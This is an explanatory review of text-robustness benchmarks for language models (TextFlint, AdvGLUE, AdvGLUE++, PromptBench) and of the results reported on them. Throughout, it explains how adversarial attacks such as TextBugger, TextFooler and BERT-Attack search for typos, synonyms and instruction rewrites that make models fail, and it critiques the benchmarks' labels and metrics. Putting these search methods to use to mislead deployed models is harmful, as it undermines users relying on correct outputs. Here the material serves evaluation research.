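Combining two changes usually lowered scores more than either change alone. In entity recognition, ten models averaged about 91 on clean text, 64 with names from outside their vocabulary, 78 with misspellings and 59 with both. Gui and colleagues point to one model, TENER, that lost 45.6 points to the combination, more than the 20.2 and 11.0 points it lost to the two changes separately. However, the 20.2 seems to be a mistake, because their main results list it for a different model and give TENER's loss as 35.7. With that figure, the separate losses add up to 46.7 points,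 so the combination did no more harm than the two changes added together.

TextFlint can also generate altered sentences for training. After retraining on them, ten aspect-sentiment models raised their average score on reversed targets from 30.0% to 45.0%, but BERT's score fell from 38.0% to 16.8%. Even when retraining works, it makes the test less informative, because the model has been trained on the same kind of change.

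### GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the altered sentences

Two later studies from Fudan, both co-written by members of the TextFlint team, tested the altered sentences on prompted OpenAI models instead of models finetuned for each task. In *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) applied 66 transformations to 21 datasets covering nine tasks. They concentrated on text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, and averaged its results over the three best-performing prompts for each dataset.

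The results below compare this model, given three worked examples in the prompt, with versions of BERT finetuned for each task. Scores are F1 for reading comprehension and entity recognition, and accuracy for the other tasks.

| Task and change | GPT-3.5, clean → altered | PDR | BERT, clean → altered | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension: sentence added to the passage | 89.64 → 68.04 | 24% | 87.09 → 32.47 | 63% |
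| Restaurant reviews: target's opinion reversed | 92.52 → 70.68 | 24% | 90.44 → 38.72 | 57% |
| Restaurant reviews: other opinions reversed | 93.01 → 70.95 | 24% | 90.55 → 53.09 | 41% |
| Entity recognition: name from another category | 57.62 → 30.93 | 46% | 91.42 → 44.42 | 51% |
| Inference: number changed | 74.99 → 41.59 | 45% | 82.97 → 46.06 | 44% |
| Inference: irrelevant sentence added | 73.66 → 37.92 | 49% | 84.43 → 55.25 | 35% |

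GPT-3.5 was clearly more robust than BERT in reading comprehension and restaurant reviews. In natural language inference, adding an irrelevant sentence lowered its score from 73.66% to 37.92%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. Chen and colleagues call its robustness to this change slightly lower than that of the finetuned models. That seems too mild, since the best finetuned model still scored 79.10%. Their abstract gives the loss as 35.74%, but this is the drop in percentage points, which is 49% of the clean score.

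They also describe GPT-3.5 as more sensitive to numbers than finetuned models, but this depends on the prompt. With three examples in the prompt, its PDR was almost the same as BERT's. With one example, its accuracy fell from 71.39% to 28.45%, a PDR of 60%.

Some altered sets were easier for GPT-3.5 than the originals. In one entity-recognition dataset, replacing names with unfamiliar ones raised its F1 score from 54.29 to 71.46, while BERT's fell from 87.35 to 78.95. The study gives no specific explanation for this. Because a change can make a test easier in some ways and harder in others, a small drop in score, or none, can hide a real difficulty.

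The balance of labels can have a similar effect. In a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, one transformation replaced a word with its opposite in 158 pairs. According to Chen and colleagues, every original pair matched in meaning and no altered pair did. A program that always answered "same" would therefore fall from 100% to 0%. BERT came close to this, falling from 82.59% to 0.00%, which suggests that it hardly detected the opposites. GPT-3.5 rose from 60.55% to 68.78%, so it did detect many of them. But a program that always answered "different" would score 100% on the altered pairs, so a high score on them is poor evidence of understanding without the score on the original pairs for comparison.

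*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared six OpenAI models, from the original GPT-3 to gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, and found that more capable models were not always more robust. On laptop reviews, with no worked examples, text-davinci-001 fell from 85.89% to 47.35% when TextFlint reversed opinions about things other than the target. The later gpt-3.5-turbo scored higher on the original reviews (88.78%) but lower on the altered ones (41.78%).

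That comparison is suggestive at best. Across prompts, gpt-3.5-turbo's scores on the altered sentences had a standard deviation of 7.4 points, more than the gap between the two models. Ye and colleagues also tested some models on only 100 sentences per dataset, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about five points. The results give little reason to think that robustness on these tasks rose steadily with each new model, but they are too imprecise to rank the six models reliably.

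### Similar tests on later models

No published study seems to have run TextFlint or its altered datasets on a model released in 2025 or 2026. *Tau-Eval* (2025), a framework for testing software that removes personal details from text, mentions the toolkit only as related work. Programmers are still writing tools of this kind, such as *perturber* (2026), a service that changes texts while preserving their meaning. TextFlint's original files have been online since 2021, so a new model may have seen them in training, which would make its results on them hard to interpret.

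Results on other altered sentences are mixed. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) reports a robustness score of 99.36% for each of three 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on datasets with known answers. The score measures how consistent a model's responses were before and after a perturbation.

Otmakhova and colleagues used GPT-4o to alter test items, with changes ranging from misspellings to new sentence structures, dialect and negation. They had about 100 altered items for each kind of change in each task. They tested eight models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, which reason at length before answering. The large models were more robust than older finetuned ones such as BERT, but natural rewriting, especially negation, hurt their performance more than flipped letters did. Larger models were more robust only to surface changes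 such as spelling, and on some tests the reasoning models were less robust than the others.

Part of the disagreement may lie in the measure. Otmakhova and colleagues count every item on which a model goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If o and m are 1 for a correct answer to the original and altered item and 0 for a wrong one, their score over N items is:

U = (100 / N) · Σ |m − o|

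Suppose a model answers 100 items before and after the change, and ten of its right answers become wrong while ten of its wrong answers become right. Its accuracy is the same as before and its PDR is zero, but U is 20. U detects instability that the average misses, but it also counts changes unrelated to the wording, since a language model may answer the same question differently on two runs. A fair reading of U would need to subtract that background rate.

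## AdvGLUE: adversarial sentences checked by people

TextFlint applies the same rules to every model, and its users have to trust that the labels still fit the altered sentences. For AdvGLUE, released in the same year, Wang and colleagues ran programs that search for changes that make a model fail, then paid people to judge most of the resulting sentences. This check matters because, by an earlier count they cite, as few as 65.5% of the sentences that such a method alters may be valid.

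### The five tasks

AdvGLUE uses five tasks from GLUE. SST-2 is the film-review task. In Quora Question Pairs (QQP), the model decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The other three are forms of natural language inference. In MNLI, also called MultiNLI, the model decides whether a second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. In RTE, it decides only whether the hypothesis follows. In QNLI, it decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. MNLI has three possible answers and the other tasks have two, so random guessing would average about 47% accuracy.

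Wang and colleagues left out GLUE tasks that had too few items or no established method of attack. They attacked all the development items in SST-2 and RTE and a sample of 1,000 from each of the larger tasks. The finished test set has 4,978 items, ranging from 304 for RTE to 1,864 for MNLI.

### How a program finds a damaging word

An attack on single words needs a surrogate model, which the program can question as often as it likes during the search. The program first ranks the words in a text x by how much the surrogate relies on them. A simple way to do this is to delete each word w in turn and see how far the probability of the correct answer y falls:

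importance(w) = p(y | x) − p(y | x without w)

The program then proposes replacements for the most important word and tries each one on the surrogate. If a replacement flips the answer, it keeps that replacement and stops. Otherwise, it typically keeps the replacement that lowered the probability most and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

The methods differ mainly in where the replacements come from. TextBugger makes typos by inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, or replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or with a lookalike, such as "0" for "o".

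TextFooler looks for synonyms. It represents each word as an embedding, a list of numbers learned in such a way that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. The closeness of two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. For AdvGLUE, TextFooler chose replacements from up to 50 neighbours of each word, with a cosine of at least 0.8 in film reviews and 0.7 in the other tasks. In a question about losing weight, it replaced "chest" with "torso".

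BERT-Attack uses BERT to predict which words could replace the original, given the rest of the sentence, and considers 48 candidates. But a word that fits may have a different meaning. In a passage about a woman who flings back the left side of her coat, for example, BERT-Attack changed "coat" to "sleeve". The method uses synonym dictionaries to try to remove words with the opposite meaning.

Two further attacks search over several changes at once. SememePSO takes its replacements from HowNet, a database that breaks the meanings of words into basic components, and looks for the best combination of them. In a question about strangers who have influenced one's life, it turned "influenced" into "infected". CompAttack, which produced "bybble", combines all these kinds of replacement. It uses the surrogate's internal workings to minimise

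L(e*) = ‖e*‖ₚ + c · g(x′)

e* is the change made to the embeddings, and the first term keeps it small. The second term falls as the altered text x′ gets closer to misleading the surrogate, and c sets the balance between the two terms. PromptBench later applied attacks of this kind to the instruction instead of the sample.

### Paraphrases, distractions and human-written items

Other attacks change the whole sentence. SCPN, a neural network trained to paraphrase, rewrites the sentence to fit one of ten common grammatical patterns. T3 alters a numerical representation of the sentence's grammatical structure and turns the result back into words. AdvFever applies 23 fixed rules that are supposed to preserve the meaning. One film review it produced begins "There exists a lot more fun than the film". The rules misled the surrogates on fewer than 7% of the items in any task.

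Distractions add irrelevant words without changing the original ones. StressTest appends a phrase such as "and true is true" or "and false is not true" to the hypothesis. CheckList adds a random username or web address. A person would ignore these additions, but a model that has learned to associate "not" with contradiction may change its answer.

CheckList and StressTest also supply items built from human-written templates. One CheckList pair contains two questions with different meanings: whether Alfred Kennedy is an analyst and whether he is becoming one. AdvSQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset, contributes sentences that look like answers. For a question about which day the Super Bowl was played, one such sentence gives the date of an invented "Champ Bowl".

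The hardest items come from ANLI (Adversarial NLI). In each of three rounds, annotators tried to write inference items that the current model would get wrong. The researchers then trained the model further on a dataset that included these items, so annotators faced a stronger model in the next round. One premise describes a Slovakian fashion model who twice appeared on the cover of Vogue Italia. The hypothesis is that she lives in Italy, and the correct answer is that it neither follows from the premise nor contradicts it. The premise leaves open where she lives, so correcting a typo or restoring a synonym would not help a model answer correctly.

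### From attack to test item

The question in one QNLI item is "What was the population of the Dutch Republic before this emigration?" The sentence paired with it begins "This was a huge influx" and breaks off at "amounted to ca.", just before the figure, so it does not contain the answer. After TextBugger split "huge" into "hu ge", the surrogate model switched to classifying the sentence as containing the answer.

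The item then had to pass two automatic filters. First, it had to mislead all three surrogates: BERT, a later model called RoBERTa, and a combination of RoBERTa models. This filter also affects how fairly AdvGLUE can compare other models. Second, at most 15% of the words could differ from the original. The typo affects one of the sentence's 16 words, or about 6%. For paraphrases, Wang and colleagues instead kept the versions closest in meaning to the original according to BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity.

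People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, made the final check. To qualify, they had to answer at least 17 of 20 ordinary GLUE questions correctly. Of the 100 people who tried each task, 70 qualified for film reviews and 33 for MNLI. Five qualified workers judged each altered item, and Wang and colleagues kept it only if at least four chose the original label. The paper does not report the votes on individual items, but under this rule at least four workers must have decided that the sentence with "hu ge" still failed to answer the question.

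Two rates describe how well an attack A did against a surrogate f. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of the items the surrogate first got right that it gets wrong after the attack. The curated ASR counts only those successes whose altered text also survived every filter and entered the final set D_c. With 1[·] equal to 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, and sums over all original items:

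ASR = Σ 1[f(x) = y] · 1[f(A(x)) ≠ y] / Σ 1[f(x) = y]

Curated ASR = Σ 1[f(x) = y] · 1[f(A(x)) ≠ y] · 1[A(x) ∈ D_c] / Σ 1[f(x) = y]

The paper's formulas divide item by item, which would mean dividing by zero whenever the surrogate got the original wrong. Wang and colleagues evidently meant the ratios of sums. On film reviews, TextBugger had an ASR of 88.08% and a curated ASR of 8.85%. If a surrogate judged 800 reviews correctly, the attack would have reversed about 705 of those answers, but only about 71 of the altered reviews would have been fit for the benchmark.

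Wang and colleagues conclude that around 90% of the examples the attacks generated either changed the meaning or misled people too. Their own breakdown gives a milder picture. These are the averages for the five attacks on single words, as percentages of the successful attacks:

| Task | Did not mislead all surrogates | Too many words changed | Annotators disagreed | Annotators chose another label | Kept |
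|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| MNLI | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| RTE | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| QNLI | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| QQP | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 4.9 |

Most of the discarded examples never reached an annotator. Many were discarded only because they did not mislead all three surrogates, which does not make a sentence ambiguous or its label wrong, so the 90% is a discard rate rather than a measure of invalid examples. The better measure is the share that annotators rejected among the examples they saw, which works out at 53% for film reviews and up to 71% for MNLI. Rejection rates this high are still a serious problem for any test that uses such attacks without a human check.

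As with TextFlint, synonyms were riskier than typos. On film reviews, people rejected about 22% of the TextBugger typos they were shown and about 63% of the TextFooler synonyms.

### How far the human check can be trusted

The annotators agreed more after the filtering. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when everyone agrees, rose from 0.26 to 0.52 on film reviews and from 0.33 to 0.67 on MNLI. Some rise was inevitable because Wang and colleagues had removed the items on which people disagreed.

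AdvGLUE's figures for human accuracy, 85% to 92% across the tasks, have a similar weakness. They compare the answer of one randomly chosen annotator with the majority answer of a group of five that includes that annotator. Since at least four of the five had to agree on every item, the expected accuracy could not be below 80%. A separate group of annotators would have given a more useful comparison.

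Some doubtful items also got through. In one QQP example in the paper, the two original questions differ because one asks about learning mixed martial arts at 26 and the other at 24. A paraphrasing attack changed the first to "You can learn MMA at 24?", which matches the second, but the label still says that the two differ. The model was marked wrong for calling them equivalent, which looks like the right answer. Such items could pass the vote by chance. If five people guessed at random between two labels, at least four would pick the original one 19% of the time (6 of 32 cases). Trained annotators rarely guess blindly, but they might do so on the many confusing sentences that attacks produce.

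About 35% of the test set, 1,760 of its 4,978 items, did not go through this vote. These are the distractions and the human-written items, which Wang and colleagues considered valid by construction or because the original datasets had already used annotators. Skipping the vote is reasonable for a distraction such as a random web address added to the end of a question. For the templates and the ANLI items, the reliability of the labels depends on the people who built the original datasets.

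### The scores of 2021

Wang and colleagues split the original items nine to one. They used examples derived from the larger part as a hidden test set and released those derived from the smaller part as a public development set. To get a score on the test set, developers had to upload their model to a server. The AdvGLUE scores below are from the hidden test set, and the GLUE scores are from GLUE's own development set. All the models were finetuned on the ordinary GLUE training data.

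| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.76 | 33.68 | 61% |
| ELECTRA | 93.16 | 41.69 | 55% |
| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 | 45% |
| T5 | 90.39 | 56.82 | 37% |
| ALBERT | 91.87 | 59.22 | 36% |
| DeBERTa | 92.67 | 60.86 | 34% |

Ordinary GLUE scores were a poor guide to these differences. ELECTRA and DeBERTa were half a point apart on GLUE but 19 points apart on AdvGLUE. BERT did worse than guessing on every AdvGLUE task, which is less surprising because the items were selected partly by testing them on a copy of BERT.

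DeBERTa, the best of the six models, got 75% of the typo items right but only 47% of those with distractions and 23% of those from ANLI. None of the models reached the 33% that guessing would give on ANLI. The average therefore combines a model's ability to read damaged text, which the typo items mostly test, with its ability to draw careful inferences from clear text, which ANLI tests.

Wang and colleagues also tested training methods designed to make models more robust. FreeLB makes small changes to the embeddings during training so that the model learns to answer correctly despite them. It raised RoBERTa's AdvGLUE score by only 0.26 points. SMART raised RoBERTa's score by 3.50 points but lowered BERT's by 3.39, and InfoBERT lowered RoBERTa's by about four. The results were probably weak because these methods protect a model against small numerical changes, while AdvGLUE includes other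 kinds of difficulty, such as appended sentences and carefully written inference problems.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4

AdvGLUE soon became a test for models that nobody had finetuned on GLUE. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, tried the version of ChatGPT from 13 February 2023 without worked examples. They used the public development set, with 576 items after they left out half of MNLI. ChatGPT had the fewest errors on every task among the models they compared:

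| Task | Items | ChatGPT errors | text-davinci-003 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 148 | 39.9% | 44.6% |
| QQP | 78 | 18.0% | 55.1% |
| MNLI | 121 | 32.2% | 44.6% |
| QNLI | 148 | 34.5% | 38.5% |
| RTE | 81 | 24.7% | 34.6% |

The paper calls these figures attack success rates and prints the 2021 formula, but they are error rates. The 39.9% is 59 wrong answers out of 148. An error rate includes sentences that the model might have misjudged before anyone altered them. Wang, Hu and colleagues did not test the unaltered versions, so their results do not show how many of ChatGPT's errors the attacks caused. One of the answers counted as wrong was "negative" for the sentence "i think you 're here for raunchy college humor", which is labelled "positive", but it is hard to be sure that ChatGPT was wrong.

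With sets this small, each error rate has a standard error of about four or five points. On film reviews, ChatGPT classified only one more sentence correctly than Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model from Google. Its lead over text-davinci-003 on QQP is much too large to be due to chance.

The same study included 1,200 items from the third and hardest round of ANLI. ChatGPT got 55.3% of them wrong, compared with about 67% for guessing. It again did best of all the models, but BART, a 407-million-parameter model finetuned on inference data, was close behind with 57.7% wrong.

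*DecodingTrust* (2023), a large evaluation of OpenAI's models, tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on both the official AdvGLUE test set and the corresponding unaltered sentences from GLUE. With the best of three prompts for each model, GPT-4 fell from 88.32% to 78.41% (a PDR of 11%) and GPT-3.5 from 79.14% to 67.37% (15%). The best finetuned model on the AdvGLUE leaderboard at the time scored 65.77%, with a PDR of 29%. GPT-3.5 was about level with that model on the altered sentences, and had lost less because it started lower. The comparison may also favour the GPT models, since the attacks had targeted models of BERT's type.

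With the simplest prompt, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 87.40% to 69.92% on film reviews but did not fall on QQP. Warning GPT-4 that an adversary might add typos or swap synonyms barely changed its average. Some of the errors were replies that did not pick any of the options. GPT-3.5 sometimes replied that a sentence was jumbled or unclear, and GPT-4 sometimes called the sentiment neutral. In conversation, either reply might be better than a guess.

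GPT-4 answered about 63% of the ANLI items correctly and GPT-3.5 about 39%, compared with 29% for the best finetuned model in 2021. This is probably the clearest sign of progress on AdvGLUE, because these items require more than ignoring misspellings.

### AdvGLUE++ and the return of unchecked labels

AdvGLUE's attacks had targeted small finetuned models, so they might have missed weaknesses specific to chatbots. *DecodingTrust* therefore added a second set, AdvGLUE++, made by attacking the open chatbots Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. It used TextBugger, TextFooler, BERT-Attack, SememePSO and another word-level method, SemAttack. These attacks try to change the score a finetuned classifier gives each label. For the chatbots, *DecodingTrust* replaced these scores with the probability of each candidate answer given the prompt.

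Both GPT models did much worse on the new sentences. The table also lists their accuracy on QQP alone.

| Test sentences | GPT-4, average | GPT-3.5, average | GPT-4, QQP | GPT-3.5, QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGLUE test set | 78.18% | 67.37% | 92.18% | 81.99% |
| AdvGLUE++, found on Alpaca | 55.64% | 49.23% | 23.14% | 24.62% |
| AdvGLUE++, found on Vicuna | 58.99% | 50.42% | 68.76% | 70.57% |
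| AdvGLUE++, found on StableVicuna | 63.34% | 59.73% | 51.02% | 56.35% |

*DecodingTrust* presents this as evidence that the GPT models remain vulnerable to strong attacks. That may be partly true, but the QQP results suggest that wrong labels are another cause. QQP has two possible answers, so a model answering at random should get about half right, not 23%. GPT-4 also led GPT-3.5 by ten points on QQP in AdvGLUE but was slightly behind in all three parts of AdvGLUE++. Wrong labels would produce both patterns. If a changed word gives one question a new meaning but the pair is still labeled equivalent, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong.

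AdvGLUE supports this suspicion, since its annotators rejected about two thirds of the altered QQP pairs they saw. The main description of how AdvGLUE++ was made mentions no similar check. Having five people judge each of its 38,054 items would have taken about 190,000 judgements. Unless people check at least a sample, nobody can tell how much of the drop from 78% to about 59% is due to a weakness of GPT-4 and how much to a fault in the test.

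### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The newest results come from aiXamine, a platform at the Qatar Computing Research Institute that runs many safety and security tests on a model. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models on all 38,054 items of AdvGLUE++ and 576 items of AdvGLUE, a count that matches the public development set without half of MNLI. AdvGLUE consists of altered film reviews, question pairs and inference problems, but the paper mistakenly describes it as a set of jailbreak prompts, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules.

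A later paper extends the tests to 121 models. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, report one score for adversarial robustness, the average of a model's accuracy on AdvGLUE and on AdvGLUE++. In most families the later model did better:

| Developer | Earlier model | Score | Later model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 62.6 | GPT-5 | 71.6 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 62.8 | Gemini 3 | 77.2 |
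| Google, open model | Gemma 3 27B | 67.3 | Gemma 4 31B | 75.2 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 66.3 | Grok 4 | 70.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 | 62.7 | Claude 4.5 | 61.6 |

Half of each score comes from AdvGLUE++, whose labels are doubtful. The per-task results suggest that Gemini 3 got about 85% on AdvGLUE and 69% on AdvGLUE++, GPT-5 about 79% and 64%, and Claude 4.5 about 72% and 51%. If many AdvGLUE++ labels are wrong, even a perfect reader would score well below 100%. The AdvGLUE figures are easier to interpret, but they are not directly comparable with GPT-4's 78% from 2023, which came from the hidden test set. The development set is public, so contamination may also have raised the newer scores.

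Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues say that larger models did better "in clean conditions (AdvGlue)" than on AdvGLUE++. But AdvGLUE is not clean, and the platform's robustness score includes no results on the unaltered sentences. It therefore mixes two things, how well a model does the tasks and how much the attacks harm it. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed language models, uses a measure on AdvGLUE++ that separates them. It compares each altered text x′ with its original x over N pairs:

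Δ = (1 / N) · Σ (1[f(x) = y] − 1[f(x′) = y])

A model that is poor at a task but indifferent to typos would have a low accuracy and a Δ near zero.

The lack of a clean score matters most for the study's most dramatic result, which concerns distillation, or training a smaller model to imitate the output of a larger one. Meta's original Llama 3.1 8B had a robustness score of 56.9, while the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 2.6. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues attribute this to a form of training that makes the model overconfident and easily disrupted by small changes. They also compared the two models' internal representations of 50 altered film reviews and found almost no similarity.

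Brittleness alone can hardly explain a score of 2.6, since a model that guessed would get nearly half of these questions right. To score that low, a model must choose the wrong answer almost every time or give answers that the scoring program doesn't recognise. Unrecognised answers seem more likely for a model trained to write long chains of reasoning. The same model also scored 10.0 on a separate test of film reviews rewritten in other styles, including versions with ordinary typos. A run on the unaltered GLUE sentences would have shown whether the attacks contributed to the low score.

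No AdvGLUE score seems to have been published for the leading models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4.

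## PromptBench: changes to the wording of the instruction

AdvGLUE's attacks alter the film review. PromptBench's attacks instead alter the instruction, which the model receives with every review in the test.

A study that cites "PromptBench" may mean either a benchmark or a software library. Zhu and colleagues released the benchmark under that name in June 2023 and later renamed it PromptRobust. In December 2023, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reused the name in *PromptBench* for a wider library for testing language models, with 12 tasks and 22 datasets. The library includes the benchmark's seven attacks, methods for writing better prompts and methods for generating new test questions. Here PromptRobust means the benchmark and PromptBench means the library.

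### One change for a whole dataset

An attack on an instruction P looks for a single change δ that does the most harm across a whole dataset D:

max over δ in C of Σ L( f([P + δ, x]), y ), summed over all (x, y) in D

Here f([P + δ, x]) is the model's answer when it receives the altered instruction followed by the sample x. The loss L grows as that answer gets further from the correct answer y, and C is the set of permitted changes, such as synonyms that are close enough in meaning. Because the sum runs over all the samples, a change that leads to a wrong answer on only one review adds little to the total. The most damaging changes tend to be those that make the task unclear.

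The search works much as it does in AdvGLUE, but it needs more answers from the model because the attacker has to try each change on many samples. Zhu and colleagues needed an average of about 100 passes through a dataset to find one altered instruction, which would mean about 87,000 answers for the 872 sentences of SST-2. So they used at most 1,000 samples from each GLUE dataset, and 200 for ChatGPT and GPT-4. For GPT-4, they reused ChatGPT's altered instructions.

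Zhu and colleagues say they aim to simulate the mistakes of ordinary users, but their results are closer to a worst case than to what a careless typist should expect. The search keeps the typos that most reduce the model's performance, whereas a user's typos are more or less random.

### How the benchmark is built

PromptRobust covers eight tasks: sentiment analysis, judging grammar, spotting duplicate sentences, natural language inference, exam questions in 57 subjects, reading comprehension, translation and mathematics. Its 13 datasets include SST-2, QQP, MNLI and others from GLUE.

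For each dataset, Zhu and colleagues wrote ten task-oriented instructions, which describe the task, and ten role-oriented ones, which give the model a role. A role-oriented instruction for film reviews begins "In the role of a sentiment analysis tool". They used each instruction both with no worked examples and with three, giving four types of prompt and 40 prompts per dataset.

The seven attacks work at four levels. The examples below all start from an instruction that begins "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer to the following problem".

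| Level | Attack | What happens to the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | TextBugger | "instructor" becomes "instructorr" and "answer" becomes "answers" |
| Characters | DeepWordBug | "instructor" becomes "iestructor" and "answer" becomes "answex" |
| Words | TextFooler | "instructor" becomes "prof" and "answer" becomes "address" |
| Words | BertAttack | "answer" becomes "sum" |
| Sentences | CheckList | The random string "KjPJJ2a7RB" appears near the end |
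| Sentences | StressTest | "and false is not true" appears near the end |
| Meaning | Semantic | The whole instruction becomes "Compute the result of" |

The semantic attack is meant to imitate how people from different countries might phrase a request. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 write versions of an instruction in six languages, including Arabic and Korean, then used Google Translate to translate them back into English.

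These changes are not equally fair tests. "Compute the result of" is arguably clearer than the original. "Calculate the address" makes no sense, and "calculate the sum" is a different instruction unless the problem is an addition.

Five people compared 100 altered instructions with their originals and found at least 85% acceptable on average. They did not judge the sentence-level attacks, which only add text. Their standard was fairly generous, since they accepted "Resolve the following mathematical answer along with" as a version of an instruction to resolve a mathematical question.

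Zhu and colleagues count 4,788 altered instructions. The total comes from attacking three instructions of each of the four types on five models, 13 datasets and seven attacks:

3 × 4 × 5 × 13 × 7 = 5,460

Two of the models, Vicuna and Llama 2, gave meaningless output on four datasets. This removes 3 × 4 × 4 × 7 = 336 instructions for each model, leaving 5,460 − 2 × 336 = 4,788. The footnote that derives this total instead subtracts 336 × 3 × 2, which counts the three instructions twice and would leave 3,444.

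The three instructions in this sum scored best out of each ten. If Zhu and colleagues chose them by their scores on the test samples, luck will have raised those clean scores a little and made the later drops look larger. Choosing the best three also leaves out of the benchmark the mediocre instructions that many people write.

### A relative measure and its weak point

Zhu and colleagues compare models by the performance drop rate (PDR), the share of its clean score that a model loses. A fall from 80% to 60% has a PDR of 0.25, while a fall from 40% to 20% has a PDR of 0.5, although both are drops of 20 points. Because the measure is relative, they can average it over tasks with different scales, such as accuracy for sentiment and BLEU for translation.

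The PDR is misleading when the clean score is close to zero. A fall from 2% to 1% gives a PDR of 0.5, although the model gets only one fewer answer in a hundred right. A rise from 1% to 3% gives a PDR of −2. The PDR can never exceed 1 but has no lower limit, so when PDRs are averaged, this one rise cancels out eight PDRs of 0.25.

Such cases occur in PromptRobust. With unaltered instructions, Vicuna averaged 12.9% on MNLI, where guessing among the three answers would give 33%. If an altered instruction had made it guess, its PDR would have been about −1.6, which would look like an improvement. When Zhu and colleagues tried one set of altered instructions, found using another model, on Vicuna, its average PDR was −1.39, with a standard deviation of 5.67, which is so large that the average is almost useless as a measure of robustness.

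### The results of 2023

Zhu and colleagues began with nine models and attacked or tested six, because the other three could barely do the tasks. Dolly, for example, got 0.53% of the QQP pairs right. These are the average PDRs of the six, with their results on film reviews for comparison:

| Model | Average PDR | Clean accuracy on SST-2 | PDR on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (13B) | 0.69 | 21.1% | 0.83 |
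| Llama 2 (13B) | 0.51 | 90.3% | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT | 0.18 | 92.9% | 0.17 |
| Flan-T5-large (0.8B) | 0.13 | 94.8% | 0.04 |
| Flan-UL2 (20B) | 0.08 | 95.9% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4 | 0.08 | not listed | 0.24 |

Vicuna's clean score of 21.1% is far below what guessing would achieve, which suggests that most of its replies were not recognisable as "positive" or "negative". Its very high PDR probably has more to do with the form of its replies than with how well it understood the instruction.

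Llama 2's average has a similar fault. Its PDR averages 0.31 on the four datasets where its clean score was better than guessing, and 0.67 on the five where it was not. On MRPC, where the task is to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning, a clean score of 49% and a PDR of 0.84 mean that the model scored about 8% with altered instructions. A model that no longer understood the instruction but still picked one of the two answers would score far higher.

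Flan-T5-large did better than ChatGPT although it is much smaller. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because it was finetuned heavily on instructions and memorised training data. Both Flan models were finetuned on a collection of tasks that grew out of the FLAN experiment, and a model that has seen thousands of labelled film reviews may recognise the task from the review alone. In that case, an illegible instruction would hardly matter. GPT-4's low average PDR may be partly due to its borrowed instructions, and its results were uneven, with a PDR of 0.24 on film reviews and 0.27 on reading comprehension.

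Changes to words lowered performance the most. BertAttack had an average PDR of 0.33 and TextFooler 0.31, followed by the semantic attack (0.22), TextBugger (0.21), DeepWordBug (0.17), CheckList (0.12) and StressTest (0.11). The paper's introduction gives 39% for word-level attacks, but its discussion of the results gives 33%, and its tables don't support the 39% figure either.

Some of this damage comes from instructions that no longer describe the task correctly. When Zhu and colleagues left out the instructions that people had found unacceptable, BertAttack's average PDR fell only slightly, to 0.31. It fell more on some datasets, from 0.42 to 0.31 on MRPC and from 0.41 to 0.28 on WNLI, a small inference dataset.

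Adding three worked examples lowered the average PDR from 0.33 to 0.21 for task-oriented instructions and from 0.34 to 0.21 for role-oriented ones. Giving the model a role therefore made almost no difference. The examples probably helped because the attacks did not alter them, and a model can infer from three labelled reviews how to label a fourth.

To find out why altered instructions changed the model's answers, Zhu and colleagues estimated each word's influence on the loss from the size of the loss's gradient for that word. In one example, a random string added to the instruction reduced the influence of the word "good" in the sample, and the model got the sentiment wrong. In another, the irrelevant addition "and true is true" increased the influence of one of the answer labels, and the model's answer changed from wrong to right. Zhu and colleagues chose these examples because the answer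 had changed, so the examples illustrate a possible mechanism but don't show how common it is.

PromptBench also combined altered instructions with AdvGLUE's altered sentences. GPT-4 got 81.5% of the answers right with neither altered and 66.9% with only the sentences altered. Adding instructions altered by TextFooler lowered this to 10.7%. With instructions altered by BertAttack, it got none of the film reviews or question pairs right. A score of zero on a two-way choice again suggests that the replies contained no answer the scoring program could recognize. Zhu and colleagues mention one such reply, "None of the above choices", from a model given a misspelled instruction.

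### When only the punctuation changes

PromptRobust's attacks sometimes change what an instruction means, so its results don't establish how models respond to changes that don't affect meaning. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept every word of the prompt and varied only its formatting. Their prompts consisted of fields such as "Passage: ..." and "Answer: ...", and the researchers changed the punctuation after the field name, the spacing between fields, the capitalization and the style of numbering.

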